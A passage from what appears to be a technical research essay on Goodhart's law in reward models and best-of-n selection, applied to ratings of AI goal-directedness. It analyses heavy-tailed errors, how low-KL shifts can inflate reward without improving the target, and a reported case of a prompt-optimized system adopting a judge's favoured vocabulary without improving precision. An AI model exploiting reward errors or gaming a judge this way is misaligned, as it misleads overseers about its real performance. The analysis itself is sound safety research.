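If the target and the error both have power-law tails, the heavier tail determines the highest ratings. When the target's tail is heavier, the correlation between rating and target approaches 1 among the top ratings, because only an exceptional output can get an exceptional rating. Agency ratings are unlikely to benefit from this if goal-directedness is a share of what a system could achieve, as in Everitt and colleagues' measure, because a share has a maximum and so cannot have a power-law tail.

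El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest not selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between rating and target. With a correlation of 0.9, the smallest fraction allowed is about the top half, and selecting only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. This limit is too strict as a general rule. It doesn't apply to normal error, and in one of their own examples, where target and error both follow power laws, the harm begins only around the top 1 in 4 million.

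For log-normal error they had no proof and relied on numerical calculation. In one case the average target rose, fell and then rose again to a new high, though they warned that the numbers might be unreliable. Gui and colleagues' theorem shows that the second rise can't last, because log-normal error is heavy-tailed and the average must return to the unselected mean. Their formulas also imply that in this example, where the target runs from 0 to 1, the average can't rise once the rating is above about 3.6.

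### Names for the outcomes

Because Majka and El-Mhamdi redefined El-Mhamdi and Hoang's terms, two of the four outcomes below have different names in the two papers.

| Average target as selection gets stricter | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to its maximum, while the correlation fades | Weak | Benign |
| Levels off below its maximum | Weak | Weak |
| Rises, then returns to the unselected average | Strong | Weak |
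| Falls to its lowest possible value | Strong, or "infinite" if there is no lowest value | Strong |

Kwa and colleagues use the term *catastrophic Goodhart* for the case where the score grows without limit but the target is no better than before optimization. To avoid ambiguity, the rest of the discussion uses the plain descriptions in the left-hand column. The case in the last row requires an error that depends on the target.

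### What shows up at realistic numbers of draws

Theorems about limits don't establish how much selection it takes to see the difference. Gui and colleagues used simulations to measure this. In their main runs, the target was spread evenly over a limited range with a standard deviation of 1. They combined it with different kinds of error, at six levels of correlation between score and target from 0.5 to 0.95. For each combination, they drew 20,000 sets of 512 outputs and tracked the average target value of the best-of-*n* winner up to *n* = 512. They counted a downturn only if the drop from the peak was statistically clear.

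| Error | Result up to *n* = 512 |
|---|---|
| Normal | Average target kept rising at all six correlations |
| Laplace | No downturn at any correlation |
| Student-t, 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom | Downturn at all six correlations |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | At the transition |
| Student-t, 30 degrees of freedom | Average target kept rising |

The average has the same limit for all Student-t errors, so with 30 degrees of freedom it must also come back down eventually. At *n* = 512, though, the factor *n*^(−1/ν) is still 0.81 for 30 degrees of freedom, compared with 0.08 for 2.5.

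A high overall correlation delayed the failure but did not prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.5, the average target peaked at *n* = 12 and had fallen by 0.50 at *n* = 512. With a correlation of 0.95, which few psychological measures reach, it peaked at *n* = 32 and fell by 0.30. The simulation uses the theorem's assumptions, so it confirms the mathematics at practical values of *n* but is no evidence of how real raters' errors are distributed. Downturns were less common when Gui and colleagues gave the target a normal distribution, which has no maximum.

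In a separate calculation with a target of 0 or 1, the best *n* was 5 for Student-t errors with 1 degree of freedom, 11 with 3, and 22 to 24 with 5. Making the errors three times as large hardly changed these values. When errors are large compared with differences in the target, their size mainly determines how much selection improves the target, and their tail determines the *n* at which the improvement stops.

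Classifying the error's tail as heavy or light can mislead in both directions. Gui and colleagues prove that mixing in a heavy-tailed component, however rare, eventually returns the average target to its unselected mean as selection gets stronger. But if only one rating in a million contains an error from that component, the best of 100 has at most a 0.01% chance of involving one, so the limit is correct but irrelevant to anyone who stops at 100 draws.

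A light-tailed error does not guarantee that higher ratings are better signs. In the earlier example, where raters open the wrong log for 1 assistant in 100, both kinds of error are normal, so the mixture is light-tailed, yet expected goal-directedness collapsed among the highest ratings. It would recover somewhat, to 0.77 at a rating of 20, but practically no assistant is rated that high. Gui and colleagues show that higher ratings are better signs for every possible target if and only if the logarithm of the error's density is *concave*, meaning that it never bends upwards. Normal and Laplace errors meet this condition, but heavy-tailed errors and mixtures of small errors with occasional large ones never do.

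### High scores at almost no KL cost

For heavy-tailed scores, the KL penalty in approval training does not limit how far a model can exploit the score's mistakes, though developers hope it will. Kwa and colleagues prove that if a score has a heavy tail and a finite average, some shift in the model's outputs makes the average score arbitrarily high while keeping the KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero (their Theorem 1).

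The construction is simple. Choose a very high threshold *t* and raise the total probability of outputs scoring above it to *c*/*t*, for some constant *c*. These outputs score at least *t*, so they add at least about *c* to the average. The KL cost is roughly

(*c*/*t*) × log(1 / original probability of exceeding *t*)

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than *t*, so the cost vanishes as the threshold rises.

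For example, suppose the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*³, so an error above 10,000 has a probability of one in a trillion. If a model produces such errors in one of every 1,000 outputs, its average score rises by 15 points, and its KL divergence from the original model is about 0.02 nats, a tenth of the divergence for best-of-2. If it instead produces errors above a million in one of every 100,000 outputs, the gain is the same and the divergence is about 0.0003 nats. Nearly all its outputs are unchanged, and the few overrated ones are no more goal-directed than the others. With an exponential tail (mean 1), either version would gain 10 points with a divergence of about 10 nats.

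Theorem 3 extends this to language models. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text. Any distribution over finished texts, including the one the construction needs, therefore corresponds to some way of choosing tokens.

Light-tailed errors do less damage. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal trained model multiplies the original probability of each output by e^(*M*/β), up to a constant. Since *M* = *G* + error, this factor is e^(*G*/β) × e^(error/β), and if target and error are independent, the second part has no effect on the distribution of *G*. The target then improves exactly as much as if the developer had trained on *G* itself with the same β, and the error only adds to the KL. If target and error are normal with equal variance, half the KL comes from raising the error, so at a given KL the target gains 71%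 of what it could have, the same share as for any other selection in that example.

This is the idea behind Theorem 4, which holds that if the target has no maximum, its average grows without limit as the penalty weakens. The theorem covers all light-tailed errors, but the borderline case needs an exception. With Laplace error of scale *b*, the average of e^(error/β) becomes infinite once β falls to *b*, and below that no best policy exists. As β approaches *b* from above, the average target approaches the same plateau as in Gui and colleagues' result.

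Theorems 5 and 6 don't involve KL. They cover keeping only outputs that score above a threshold, then raising the threshold. If the error is subexponential and the target's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average target among the kept outputs returns to its unselected mean. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential (and free of sudden jumps), that average grows without limit, provided the target has no maximum. The proof of Theorem 5 relies on how flat a heavy tail is. With the 1/*x*³ tail, an output whose target is one point higher is 3% more likely to exceed a threshold of 100 and 0.3% more likely to exceed a threshold of 1,000. With standard normal error, one extra point makes an output about 15,000 times as likely to exceed a threshold of 10.

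Theorem 1 shows that bad low-KL models exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to raise both the score and the KL, possibly improving the target along the way. In the numerical example, a run that samples ten million outputs has a 1 in 100,000 chance of sampling one with an error above 10,000, so it would have to reach such outputs through less extreme ones that resemble them.

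Best-of-*n* can't carry out the construction, because it makes no output more than *n* times as likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) bounds how far it can inflate the score. If the chance of a score exceeding *x* shrinks at least as fast as e^(−*x*^θ), up to constants, the gain in score from best-of-*n* is at most of order (log *n*)^(1/θ). Normal tails correspond to θ = 2, exponential tails to θ = 1 and heavy tails to θ below 1. Going from 10 draws to 1,000 triples log *n*, so this expression grows by a factor of 1.7 for θ = 2, 3 for θ = 1 and 9 for θ = 0.5.

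They conclude that best-of-*n* avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart, but the bound applies only to the score. If the error has a tail with θ = 0.5, the score grows slowly, but the average of a bounded target still returns to its starting value. The bound does not cover power-law errors such as Student's *t*, which have heavier tails.

For training, Zhang and colleagues propose replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in an output's probability more heavily. In the example with the 1/*x*³ tail, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 14 nats for the first version of the shift and 18 for the second, so the penalty grows rather than vanishes as the shift becomes more extreme.

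### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two publicly downloadable reward models: a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens each. They also generated 16,000 short texts with Llama 7B-chat and scored those with Starling.

The scores for the chat model's texts looked roughly normally distributed, and so did the small model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, and an outlier might indicate a heavy-tailed distribution. The researchers give more weight to the chat model's texts because training doesn't start from a model that writes random tokens.

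Random samples rarely reach the extremes, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary outputs, but its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. Producing it 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02 and add 13 nats of KL divergence from the chat model. Raising the average substantially with little divergence, as in Theorem 1, would require far higher scores or far more likely texts.

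This evidence suggests light tails, but only within the range sampled. If one output in 100,000 came from a heavy-tailed component, a sample of 16,000 texts would include none of these outputs 85% of the time. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and a different search might do better. Both models are also small and old. Zhang and colleagues (2026) agree that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, and had to create heavy-tailed scores artificially for one of their experiments. In another, they attacked a reward model through its input tokens and describe the resulting scores as heavy-tailed.

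The samples also show the distribution of scores, not of errors. If error and target are independent, this matters little, because a heavy-tailed error would make the score heavy-tailed too. But independent, light-tailed errors alone would not easily explain the overoptimization curves that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the target, though they note that the reward models in those experiments may have had heavier tails.

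Gui and colleagues provide more direct evidence against independence. They tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task. In six of the 65 combinations, all in code generation, the top eighth of answers by score had a smaller share of correct answers than the full set, which independent error can't cause.

### Ratings on a scale from 1 to 7

None of these theorems is about rating scales, so their implications for agency ratings are inferences, not findings of the papers. If people rate agency from 1 to 7 and goal-directedness uses the same scale, no error can be larger than 6, so the error can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. It also can't be fully independent of the target, because raters can't overrate an assistant that deserves a 7.

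The theorems apply more naturally one step earlier. Suppose that a rater forms an impression, which is the target plus an independent error of any size, and then reports it on the scale, giving a 7 to everything above some level. In the example where half of all assistants finish the job, let that level be an impression of 2. If best-of-*n* picks at random among tied winners, the share of winners that finish the job approaches these values as *n* grows:

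| Error in the impression | No ceiling | Ceiling at 2 | Outputs rated 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% | 87% | 9% |
| Laplace | 80% | 80% | 8% |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 50% | 82% | 6% |

The ceiling on ratings makes goal-directedness level off in all three cases. It prevents the return to the average under heavy-tailed error and cuts off the last part of the improvement under normal error. Once almost every set of draws contains a 7, which takes about 50 draws here, further sampling changes nothing. Levelling off at that point would therefore not show that raters' errors have exponential tails, because the ratings would reach the top of the scale whatever the errors were.

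The scale also limits how much one rater's mistake can change the average score. If five raters score an assistant and one of them opens the wrong log, the average moves by at most 1.2 points.

A reward model trained on these ratings usually removes the ceiling by breaking ties. For example, it might give 7.4 to one output and 9.1 to another when every rater would give both a 7. The part of each score above 7 is then reward-model error, and the effect of strong selection depends on the tail of that error. If the reward model has picked up differences that raters noticed but had no room to report, its extra range could improve the choice. If its errors are independent and heavy-tailed, strong selection brings both the human rating and goal-directedness back to their unselected averages. Selecting on the human ratings themselves could never have this effect.

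Cutting the reward model's scores off at 7 would restore the ceiling. It would also block the exploitation through small shifts in Theorem 1, since on a scale from 1 to 7 a shift of 0.02 nats can raise the average score by at most 0.6 points, compared with 15 in the power-law example. Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping can do harm where extreme values are real, as in stock trading, because it removes the system's incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses. For agency ratings, clipping would prevent the developer from telling the best assistants apart, but the raters couldn't do that on this scale either.

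A developer can check the tail before deciding. Gui and colleagues recommend looking at the scores of outputs known to be bad, because differences among those scores come from error alone. For agency, these could be 10,000 assistants that stopped when they lost their password. If the error is normal, none of them would be expected to score more than five standard deviations above the group's average. With Laplace error the expected number is about four, and with Student-t error (3 degrees of freedom) it is about sixteen. This test doesn't work on the human ratings themselves, because raters can't give a score above 7, however strong their impression.

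## When the error depends on the target

Most of the theorems about tails assume that errors are independent of the target, so raters make the same kinds of mistakes about assistants that finish their jobs as about assistants that stop. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this assumption is false for reward models, because open reward models look light-tailed, and light-tailed errors that were independent of the target would not easily explain why gold scores fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

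An output that gets a high score by mistake may contain features that people dislike, so selecting for large errors also selects for poor outputs. Kwa and colleagues suggest that someone might build reward models whose errors are unrelated to what people value, though they don't say how.

They also allow for heavy-tailed errors, either only in Gao and colleagues' reward models or also in the open ones, where a better search might find them. The error could also be independent and light-tailed but irregular, like the error from occasionally opening the wrong log.

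So dependence between the error and the target is a plausible explanation, but nobody has confirmed it. Gao and colleagues' set-up gives every answer both a proxy score and a gold score, so one could test this directly. One could plot the difference between the two scores against the gold score and see whether the average or spread of the difference changes.

### Errors that are unbiased at every level

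Ratings can lose their validity under optimization even if raters are right on average about every kind of assistant. Kwa and colleagues give an example. Suppose goal-directedness is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Raters judge an assistant perfectly if it is more than one standard deviation from the mean. For the assistants in between, their errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.

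An assistant can then get a 4 either because its goal-directedness is 4, which is extremely rare, or because it is an ordinary assistant that the rater overrates by 3 to 5 points, which is much more common. Average goal-directedness falls from 0.89 among assistants rated 1.5 to 0.45 among those rated 3 and 0.29 among those rated 4.

A direct calculation gives a limit of 1 for the average target as ratings become extreme, whereas Kwa and colleagues state that it returns to zero. Nearly all assistants with extreme ratings are ordinary ones, and those at the top of the ordinary range need the smallest error to reach such a rating. The average recovers slowly and is only 0.56 at a rating of 10, which almost no assistant would get. With independent normal errors, the average would have risen without limit.

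### When target and error are jointly normal

Some kinds of dependence do much less damage. Majka and El-Mhamdi study the case where target and error are jointly normal, with any covariance between them. Each extra point of rating then raises the expected target by

(Var(*G*) + Cov(*G*, error)) / (Var(*G*) + Var(error) + 2 Cov(*G*, error))

With a covariance of zero, this is the constant discount of regressional Goodhart.

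In the ten-point example, goal-directedness had a variance of 3 and the error a variance of 1, so each rating point corresponded to 0.75 points of goal-directedness. If raters tend to overrate the more goal-directed assistants, with a covariance of 1, each rating point corresponds to 0.67 points. If raters tend to underrate those assistants, with a covariance of −1, it corresponds to a full point. Underrating the more goal-directed assistants makes differences in rating smaller, so each rating point corresponds to a larger difference in goal-directedness.

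Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the target varies more than the error. The covariance then can't be negative enough to make the numerator negative, so expected goal-directedness always rises with the rating, and the outcome stays benign in their sense.

Without that condition, higher ratings can predict less goal-directedness. Suppose goal-directedness has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 3, and their covariance is −1.5. Each extra point of goal-directedness then comes with an error that is 1.5 points lower on average, so the rating drops by half a point. This might happen if raters found quiet, methodical assistants lifeless. Each extra point of rating then predicts half a point less goal-directedness, so even choosing the higher-rated of two assistants lowers goal-directedness on average.

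In all these cases the error and the target are jointly normal, so an extra rating point predicts the same change in the target at every rating. Dependence between them can make ratings less informative, more informative or misleading, but it can't explain a target that first rises and then falls as *n* grows in best-of-*n* selection.

### A target that goes to zero

In their other example, Majka and El-Mhamdi give the worst outputs the largest errors. The target follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. For an output with target *G*, the chance of an error above *x* (for *x* of at least 1) is

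e^(−*G*(*x*^*k* − 1))

With *k* = 2, an output with a target of 1 has a 5% chance of an error above 2, while an output with a target of 0.1 has a 74% chance. Averaged over all outputs, the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*^*k*, a power law.

Here the average target falls to zero, its lowest possible value, whereas independent heavy-tailed error can only return it to its starting value. A very high rating nearly always comes from a very large error, which nearly always belongs to an output with hardly any of the target property. Among outputs rated above *m*, the average target approaches 1/*m*^*k*.

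Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that the target falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Among outputs rated above 100, the average target is about 0.0001 for *k* = 2 and 0.000001 for *k* = 3. But the lighter tail also makes ratings above 100 rarer, by the same factor. If we select the same fraction of outputs in each case, the difference disappears in the limit, because the average target roughly equals the fraction selected, whatever *k* is. At more ordinary selection pressure, the lighter tail is safer. Among the top 0.1% of outputs, the average target is about 0.001 for *k* = 2, but for *k* = 3 it is still about 1, the same as without selection.

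This error is heavy-tailed only when one pools all the outputs. Among outputs with the same target value, the chance of a large error shrinks at least exponentially as the size of the error grows. The power law comes entirely from mixing outputs whose errors have different spreads. Someone who found a heavy tail in the pooled errors and applied the theorems for independent error would wrongly expect selection to end up no worse than chance.

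### When raters are more erratic about worse systems

Gui and colleagues isolate the effect of spread. They suppose that errors are normal at every level of the target, but with a standard deviation σ that depends on the level. For an output with target *r*, the logarithm of the probability density of a rating *s* is, apart from terms that don't grow with *s*,

−*s*²/(2σ²) + *sr*/σ²

The first term contains only the spread and grows with the square of the rating. The term containing the target grows only in proportion to the rating, so the first term dominates at high enough ratings. As selection gets stronger, the average target therefore approaches whichever target value has ratings that vary most. If that value is below average, best-of-*n* does worse than picking an output at random.

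In their simulations, the target was spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73, and the error was 7.4 times as spread out for the worst outputs as for the best.

| Correlation of score and target | *n* at which the average target peaked |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 32 |
| 0.9 and 0.95 | No decline established by 512 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the average target at *n* = 512 was 1.94 below its peak. The target can't exceed 1.73, so the outputs selected there were worse than average. With a correlation of 0.8, the average target fell by 0.60 after *n* = 32, even though the score still put 83% of pairs in the right order.

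The direction of the dependence matters. When Gui and colleagues made the error most spread out for the best outputs, the average target was highest at *n* = 512 for all six correlations. It also didn't decline when they made the error equally spread out at both ends of the range. With equal spreads, the first term is the same at both ends, so the second term determines the result, and it favours the better outputs.

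### The crossover for agency ratings

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* gives the crossover formula for the simplest case, in which every answer is either right or wrong. The highest of *n* normal draws lies roughly √(2 log *n*) standard deviations above the mean. So if right answers have the higher mean score and wrong answers the larger standard deviation, the highest-scoring right and wrong answers score equally when √(2 log *n*) equals the difference in means divided by the difference in standard deviations.

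Suppose half of a developer's candidate assistants are goal-directed. The goal-directed assistants' ratings average 1 point higher than the others' and have a standard deviation of 1. As before, the formula puts the crossover at about 260 draws if the others' ratings have a standard deviation of 1.3, and at about 7 if it is 1.5. A direct calculation gives the following shares of goal-directed assistants among the winners.

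| *n* | Standard deviation 1.3 for the others | Standard deviation 1.5 for the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 69% | 65% |
| 15 | 71% | 61% |
| 260 | 64% | 35% |
| 3,000 | 51% | 12% |

The crossover is only a rough guide to when selection starts to do harm. At a standard deviation of 1.3, the best *n* is about 15, and selection still beats chance at *n* = 3,000. At 1.5, the best *n* is about 5, and selection is worse than chance once *n* reaches about 60. *Tail Competition* warns that the approximation behind the formula is unreliable for small *n*.

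The same calculation shows where on the scale the ratings fail. With a standard deviation of 1.3, the share of goal-directed assistants rises with the rating up to about the 95th percentile and then declines. With 1.5, the decline starts at about the 84th percentile. One mechanism can therefore make the ratings misleading mainly in the tail when the spreads differ slightly, or over a sizeable part of the upper range when they differ more.

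### Do systems without stable goals vary more?

The example assumes that assistants without stable goals get more varied ratings. One argument for this is that a goal constrains behaviour. An assistant that is really copying customer records has to spend most of its steps on the records, and most of what it writes will be about them. An assistant without a stable goal lacks this constraint, so it may write two sentences or a passionate page, depending on small details of the prompt. It may also get stuck in a loop that looks like great persistence.

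Ratings may instead vary more among goal-directed systems, because these systems adapt their behaviour to the obstacles they meet. One such assistant might silently work around a missing password, while another writes a long plan and asks for help. Assistants without goals might all fall back on the same stock phrases. Their ratings would then vary less, and the highest ratings would be the most trustworthy.

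To test whether the error depends on the target, a tester could sort assistants by whether they finish the job after losing their password. People who don't know the results would rate all the assistants, and the tester would compare the spread of ratings in the two groups. The assistants should have the same task and similar instructions, so that differences between tasks aren't mistaken for differences between assistants. Collecting several ratings for each assistant would also show how much of any extra spread comes from disagreement between raters, which averaging can reduce.

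A hundred assistants in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference between standard deviations of 1 and 1.3, but far too few to locate the crossover. The estimated difference of 0.3 would have a standard error of about 0.12. Raising the estimate by that much puts the crossover at about 18 draws, while lowering it by the same amount puts it at more than 2 million. The tester also needs to look at the high ratings separately, because extra variation among low ratings increases the standard deviation but can't produce a winner.

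### How often reward models fail this way

Reward models often give wrong answers more varied scores than right ones. *Tail Competition* covers 2,878 pairings of a language model with a problem, mostly in mathematics and programming, and uses six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each pairing. In about 71% of the cases, right answers had the higher average score but wrong answers had the larger variance, the pattern that should eventually make best-of-*n* fail.

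Yet for the four reward models with detailed results, average accuracy kept rising up to 8,192 draws. With the smallest model, it rose from 32.6% at 32 draws to 37.3% at 8,192. Accuracy with that model fell from 15.8% to 3.7% on the problems where more sampling did harm, but the gains on other problems outweighed this loss.

The size of the difference in spread helps explain why the pattern is common but the harm is not. In one set of answers to school mathematics problems, right answers scored 1.2 points higher on average, with standard deviations of 0.70 for right answers and 1.18 for wrong ones. By the formula, the crossover comes at 22 draws. In a set of harder problems with another reward model, the means were 4.4 apart and the standard deviations were 4.36 and 4.47, so the crossover is beyond any number of draws anyone could make. Both calculations pool many problems, so they are only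 illustrations. Scores in the first set were also skewed towards low values, so the formula, which assumes normal distributions, probably exaggerates the danger there.

In six of the 65 combinations that Gui and colleagues tested, the top eighth of answers was worse than the full set. All six failures came from Python programming. The other four tasks were mathematics, science questions, general knowledge and following instructions. Four language models from 2024 produced the answers, with 32 to each question.

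The scores in these six cases seem to have been poor throughout, not just at the top. In four of them, the best choice was *n* = 1, meaning no selection. In the other two, accuracy peaked at *n* = 2. Rank accuracy in the six cases ranged from 39% to 54%, where random scores would get 50%, so an ordinary check of the whole range would have revealed the problem. However, with only 32 answers per question, the study can't detect a defect confined to the top 1%.

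The wrong programs that got top scores were about 13% longer than other wrong programs, and more often included a description of what the function does and explanatory text around the code. They were less likely to include examples or checks of the result. This is only a correlation, but the reward models may have given higher scores for signs of careful work that a program can have even when it doesn't work, which resembles the worry about agency cues.

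The relationship between reward score and correctness also depended on which language model wrote the answers. Among the eighth of programs that a reward model called Eurus scored highest, the share that were correct was 13 points above average for programs by Llama 3 8B and 13 points below average for those by Claude 3 Haiku. The other five failing reward models also did well with some language models and badly with others. In Brunswik's terms, each language model is a different ecology. A rating scheme validated on one family of assistants could therefore rank another family backwards.

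Gui and colleagues ran a more closely controlled experiment on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. One language model wrote 256 answers to each problem, and four reward models scored the same answers with and without the question. When the reward models saw the question, none showed a clear decline in accuracy. When the 8-billion-parameter Tulu reward model saw only the answers, accuracy peaked at *n* = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower by *n* = 256.

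Tulu's failure may have come from a change of format rather than from the missing question. In the version that failed, the researchers left out the question and presented the answer as if the user had written it. The answers Tulu scored highest were then shorter than the rest and less likely to contain a marked final result. When the researchers kept the usual chat format and replaced the question with a note that it had been omitted, there was no clear decline.

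The rule of thumb for locating a defect puts the turn in this calibration curve near the 75th percentile, well below the extreme, though this estimate can be too low. Tulu's rank accuracy also fell from 74% to 58%, so the score had lost much of its information across the range.

### Why the tail of the scores is not enough

A developer therefore cannot tell from the ratings alone whether to draw more or fewer assistants. Swapping the labels in the example of the two groups gives the goal-directed assistants the lower average rating and the larger spread. Each group is still half of the total, so the overall distribution of ratings is the same as before. But with a standard deviation of 1.5, the share of goal-directed winners is now 35% at *n* = 5 and 88% at *n* = 3,000.

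Gui and colleagues found the same problem in their real data. They tried to predict in which combinations a lower *n* would improve accuracy on held-out answers. They measured how often each predictor ranked a combination that would benefit above one that wouldn't, which guessing would do 50% of the time. The spread of the top scores ranked them correctly 36% of the time, compared with 98% for the share of correct answers among the top scores and 97% for rank accuracy. Both of the latter measures require knowing which answers are correct.

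When the error depends on the target, we therefore need a second group to compare with the assistants known to have failed, whose ratings are enough to check on their own if errors are independent. Suppose 40 of 10,000 assistants that stopped when they lost their password scored above a high threshold, compared with 20 of 10,000 that carried on. If the two kinds are equally common, an assistant above the threshold has a two-thirds chance of being one that stops, whether the tails are light or heavy.

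## When training produces the cue directly

Choosing among assistants doesn't change why each one talks the way it does. An assistant that keeps working towards a complete copy of the customer records has progress and obstacles to report, so goal-directedness tends to produce talk of goals. A rater can then infer goal-directedness from the talk. Training on raters' approval can produce the talk directly. If raters prefer replies containing "I want to get this finished for you", training makes that sentence more likely, even in an assistant that will stop when it loses its password.

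Training that produces the cue directly is an example of causal Goodhart. The proxy and the target were correlated because the target caused the proxy, or because something else caused both, so raising the proxy directly doesn't change the target. For example, dyeing your hair grey makes you look older but doesn't age you.

### Selecting a cue and installing it

Suppose 200 of 1,000 assistants are goal-directed. Of those 200, 160 (80%) talk about wanting to finish, as do 80 of the other 800 (10%). If a developer keeps only the assistants that talk this way, 240 remain, and 67% of them are goal-directed, up from 20%. If the developer instead trains all 1,000 to talk this way and changes nothing else, 200 of them (20%) are still goal-directed.

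Best-of-n selection from a fixed pool depends only on the pool's calibration curve, and drawing more outputs doesn't change that curve. Selection can therefore use a correlation whatever its cause. Training does change the curve, because it changes how often systems with and without goals show the cue.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports a case in which optimization produced a cue directly. An automated procedure revised the standing instructions of a system that identifies defects, and the system began to use the vocabulary that an automated judge rewarded. The share of its rationales that the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while its precision at identifying defects stayed the same. The new vocabulary was not extreme. This is a single production example, and the optimization changed a prompt instead of the model's weights.

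This loss would be hard to distinguish from the regressional kind using overoptimization curves, as Gao and colleagues expected. Suppose optimization raises the proxy score by 1 point, with 0.6 coming from more informative answers and 0.4 from extra length that doesn't affect quality. The gold score then rises by 0.6, as it would if the 0.4 came from lucky errors in the scoring. As long as the split stays the same, the gold score climbs at 60% of the proxy's rate in both cases and never peaks. Gao and colleagues even treat independent noise as a special case of causal Goodhart, since noise raises the score without raising quality.

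They say that selecting for length yields longer answers that are no better, which fits training more closely than best-of-n. Best-of-n picks from a fixed pool, and if the informative answers in that pool tend to be longer, picking longer answers still gives more informative ones on average.

A rater who judges a single assistant sees only what it wrote, not how the cue's validity changes under optimization. A sentence about wanting to finish is weaker evidence of agency when more systems without goals now write it too. Many such systems can write it even if it is short and ordinary.

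### What the sentence is worth to a rater

The *likelihood ratio* of a cue is how many times more common it is among goal-directed systems than among others. Before training, the cue appears in 80% of goal-directed systems and 10% of the others, so the ratio is 8. If training raises those rates to 95% and 76%, the ratio falls to 1.25.

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio. If 20% of systems are goal-directed, the odds that a given system is goal-directed are 0.25 before we see the cue. A ratio of 8 raises them to 2, a probability of 67%. A ratio of 1.25 raises them to only 0.31, or 24%, barely above the original 20%. The cue's ecological validity, its correlation with goal-directedness, falls from 0.66 to 0.19.

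This effect can occur even if training does not favour systems without goals. In both groups, about three quarters of the systems that lacked the sentence gained it through training. Most of the goal-directed systems already had it, so nearly all the systems that gained it were ones without goals.

The absence of the cue is still informative after training. Of the systems without it, 5.3% were goal-directed before training and 5.0% are afterwards. But only 202 of the 1,000 systems now lack the cue, down from 760, so raters can use this evidence much less often.

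To see what happens to stronger and weaker versions of the cue, suppose 77% of the systems without goals learn to talk exactly as goal-directed ones do, some briefly and some at length, and the rest don't change. The likelihood ratio for the ordinary sentence again falls from 8 to 1.25.

| Strength of the cue | Likelihood ratio before | Probability of goal-directedness before | Likelihood ratio after | Probability after |
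|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint | 2 | 33% | 1.13 | 22% |
| Ordinary | 8 | 67% | 1.25 | 24% |
| Emphatic | 50 | 93% | 1.29 | 24% |

The cue loses between 85% and 94% of its effect on the probability at every strength, so the breakdown is nearly uniform. Under extremal Goodhart, the faint and ordinary versions would instead stay as informative as before. A rater who distrusted only the most emphatic assistants would gain little, because the cue has become almost as uninformative in ordinary ones.

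### How a rare failure reaches every user

Training can also spread a failure from the extremes to nearly the whole range. In the earlier example, the ratings were perfect except for the top 1% of replies, which were moving but worthless. Suppose training raises the share of such replies to 95%. A researcher ranking the original system's replies would still find that the ratings fail only above the 99th percentile, but a user who sees only the trained system would find that they fail above the 5th.

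The general argument has four premises:

1. Training moves the whole distribution of a system's outputs towards behaviour that used to be rare.
2. The cue is cheaper to produce than the goal-directedness it used to indicate.
3. Users meet only trained systems.
4. Raters go on interpreting the cue as they did before.

If all four premises hold, users see the cue in nearly every system, it seldom comes with the goal-directedness they expect, and they overrate the agency of most systems. Each premise is open to an objection, and some objections weaken the argument more than others.

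### How far training moves a system

Selection can also make users see rare replies often. If the top-scoring 1% of drafts were worthless, a service that always returned the best-scoring of 300 drafts would show a worthless reply 95% of the time. But it would have to write 300 drafts for every request, and its developer could end the effect at any time by returning the first draft instead. Training changes the model once, and the change affects every later request.

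Wahi compares idealized training with best-of-n in a calculation with five possible outputs. The output with the highest proxy score has a true value of only 0.1 and starts with a probability of 0.5%. Training at the strongest setting raises that probability to a third, which best-of-n would match at about *n* = 81. The average true value rises and then falls under both methods, so the shape of the curve does not distinguish them.

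The difference is greater for behaviour too rare to appear in any sample of practical size. A language model already gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability, so training makes such behaviour more likely rather than newly possible. However, as Gao and colleagues note, best-of-n searches close to the original model, while each step of reinforcement learning starts from the model that the previous step produced. A reply that mentions the assistant's aim in every sentence may be too rare to find in a billion drafts, but training could still produce one if it first made one mention common, then two, then five.

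With the numbers in the Bayesian example, a limit on KL divergence would have to be very tight to prevent this. Raising the share of replies that contain the cue from 10% to 76% requires a divergence of only 1.22 nats, about the same as best-of-8. Raising a behaviour from 1% of replies to 95% requires 4.2 nats, less than best-of-300. Under a limit of 0.1 nats, the cue could rise from 10% to only about 26% of replies, and it would keep a likelihood ratio of about 3. But 0.1 nats is half the divergence of best-of-2, which leaves little room for training to improve anything else.

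Wahi also gives a general limit. If the errors span a range of width *w*, optimization can increase the average overrating by at most

*w* × √(KL/2)

When *w* is 1, the increase is guaranteed to be no more than 0.1 only if the KL is 0.02 nats or less. This is a worst case, and the actual harm depends on the direction in which training moves the system. Training could go much further without harm if it moved towards behaviour that raters judge accurately.

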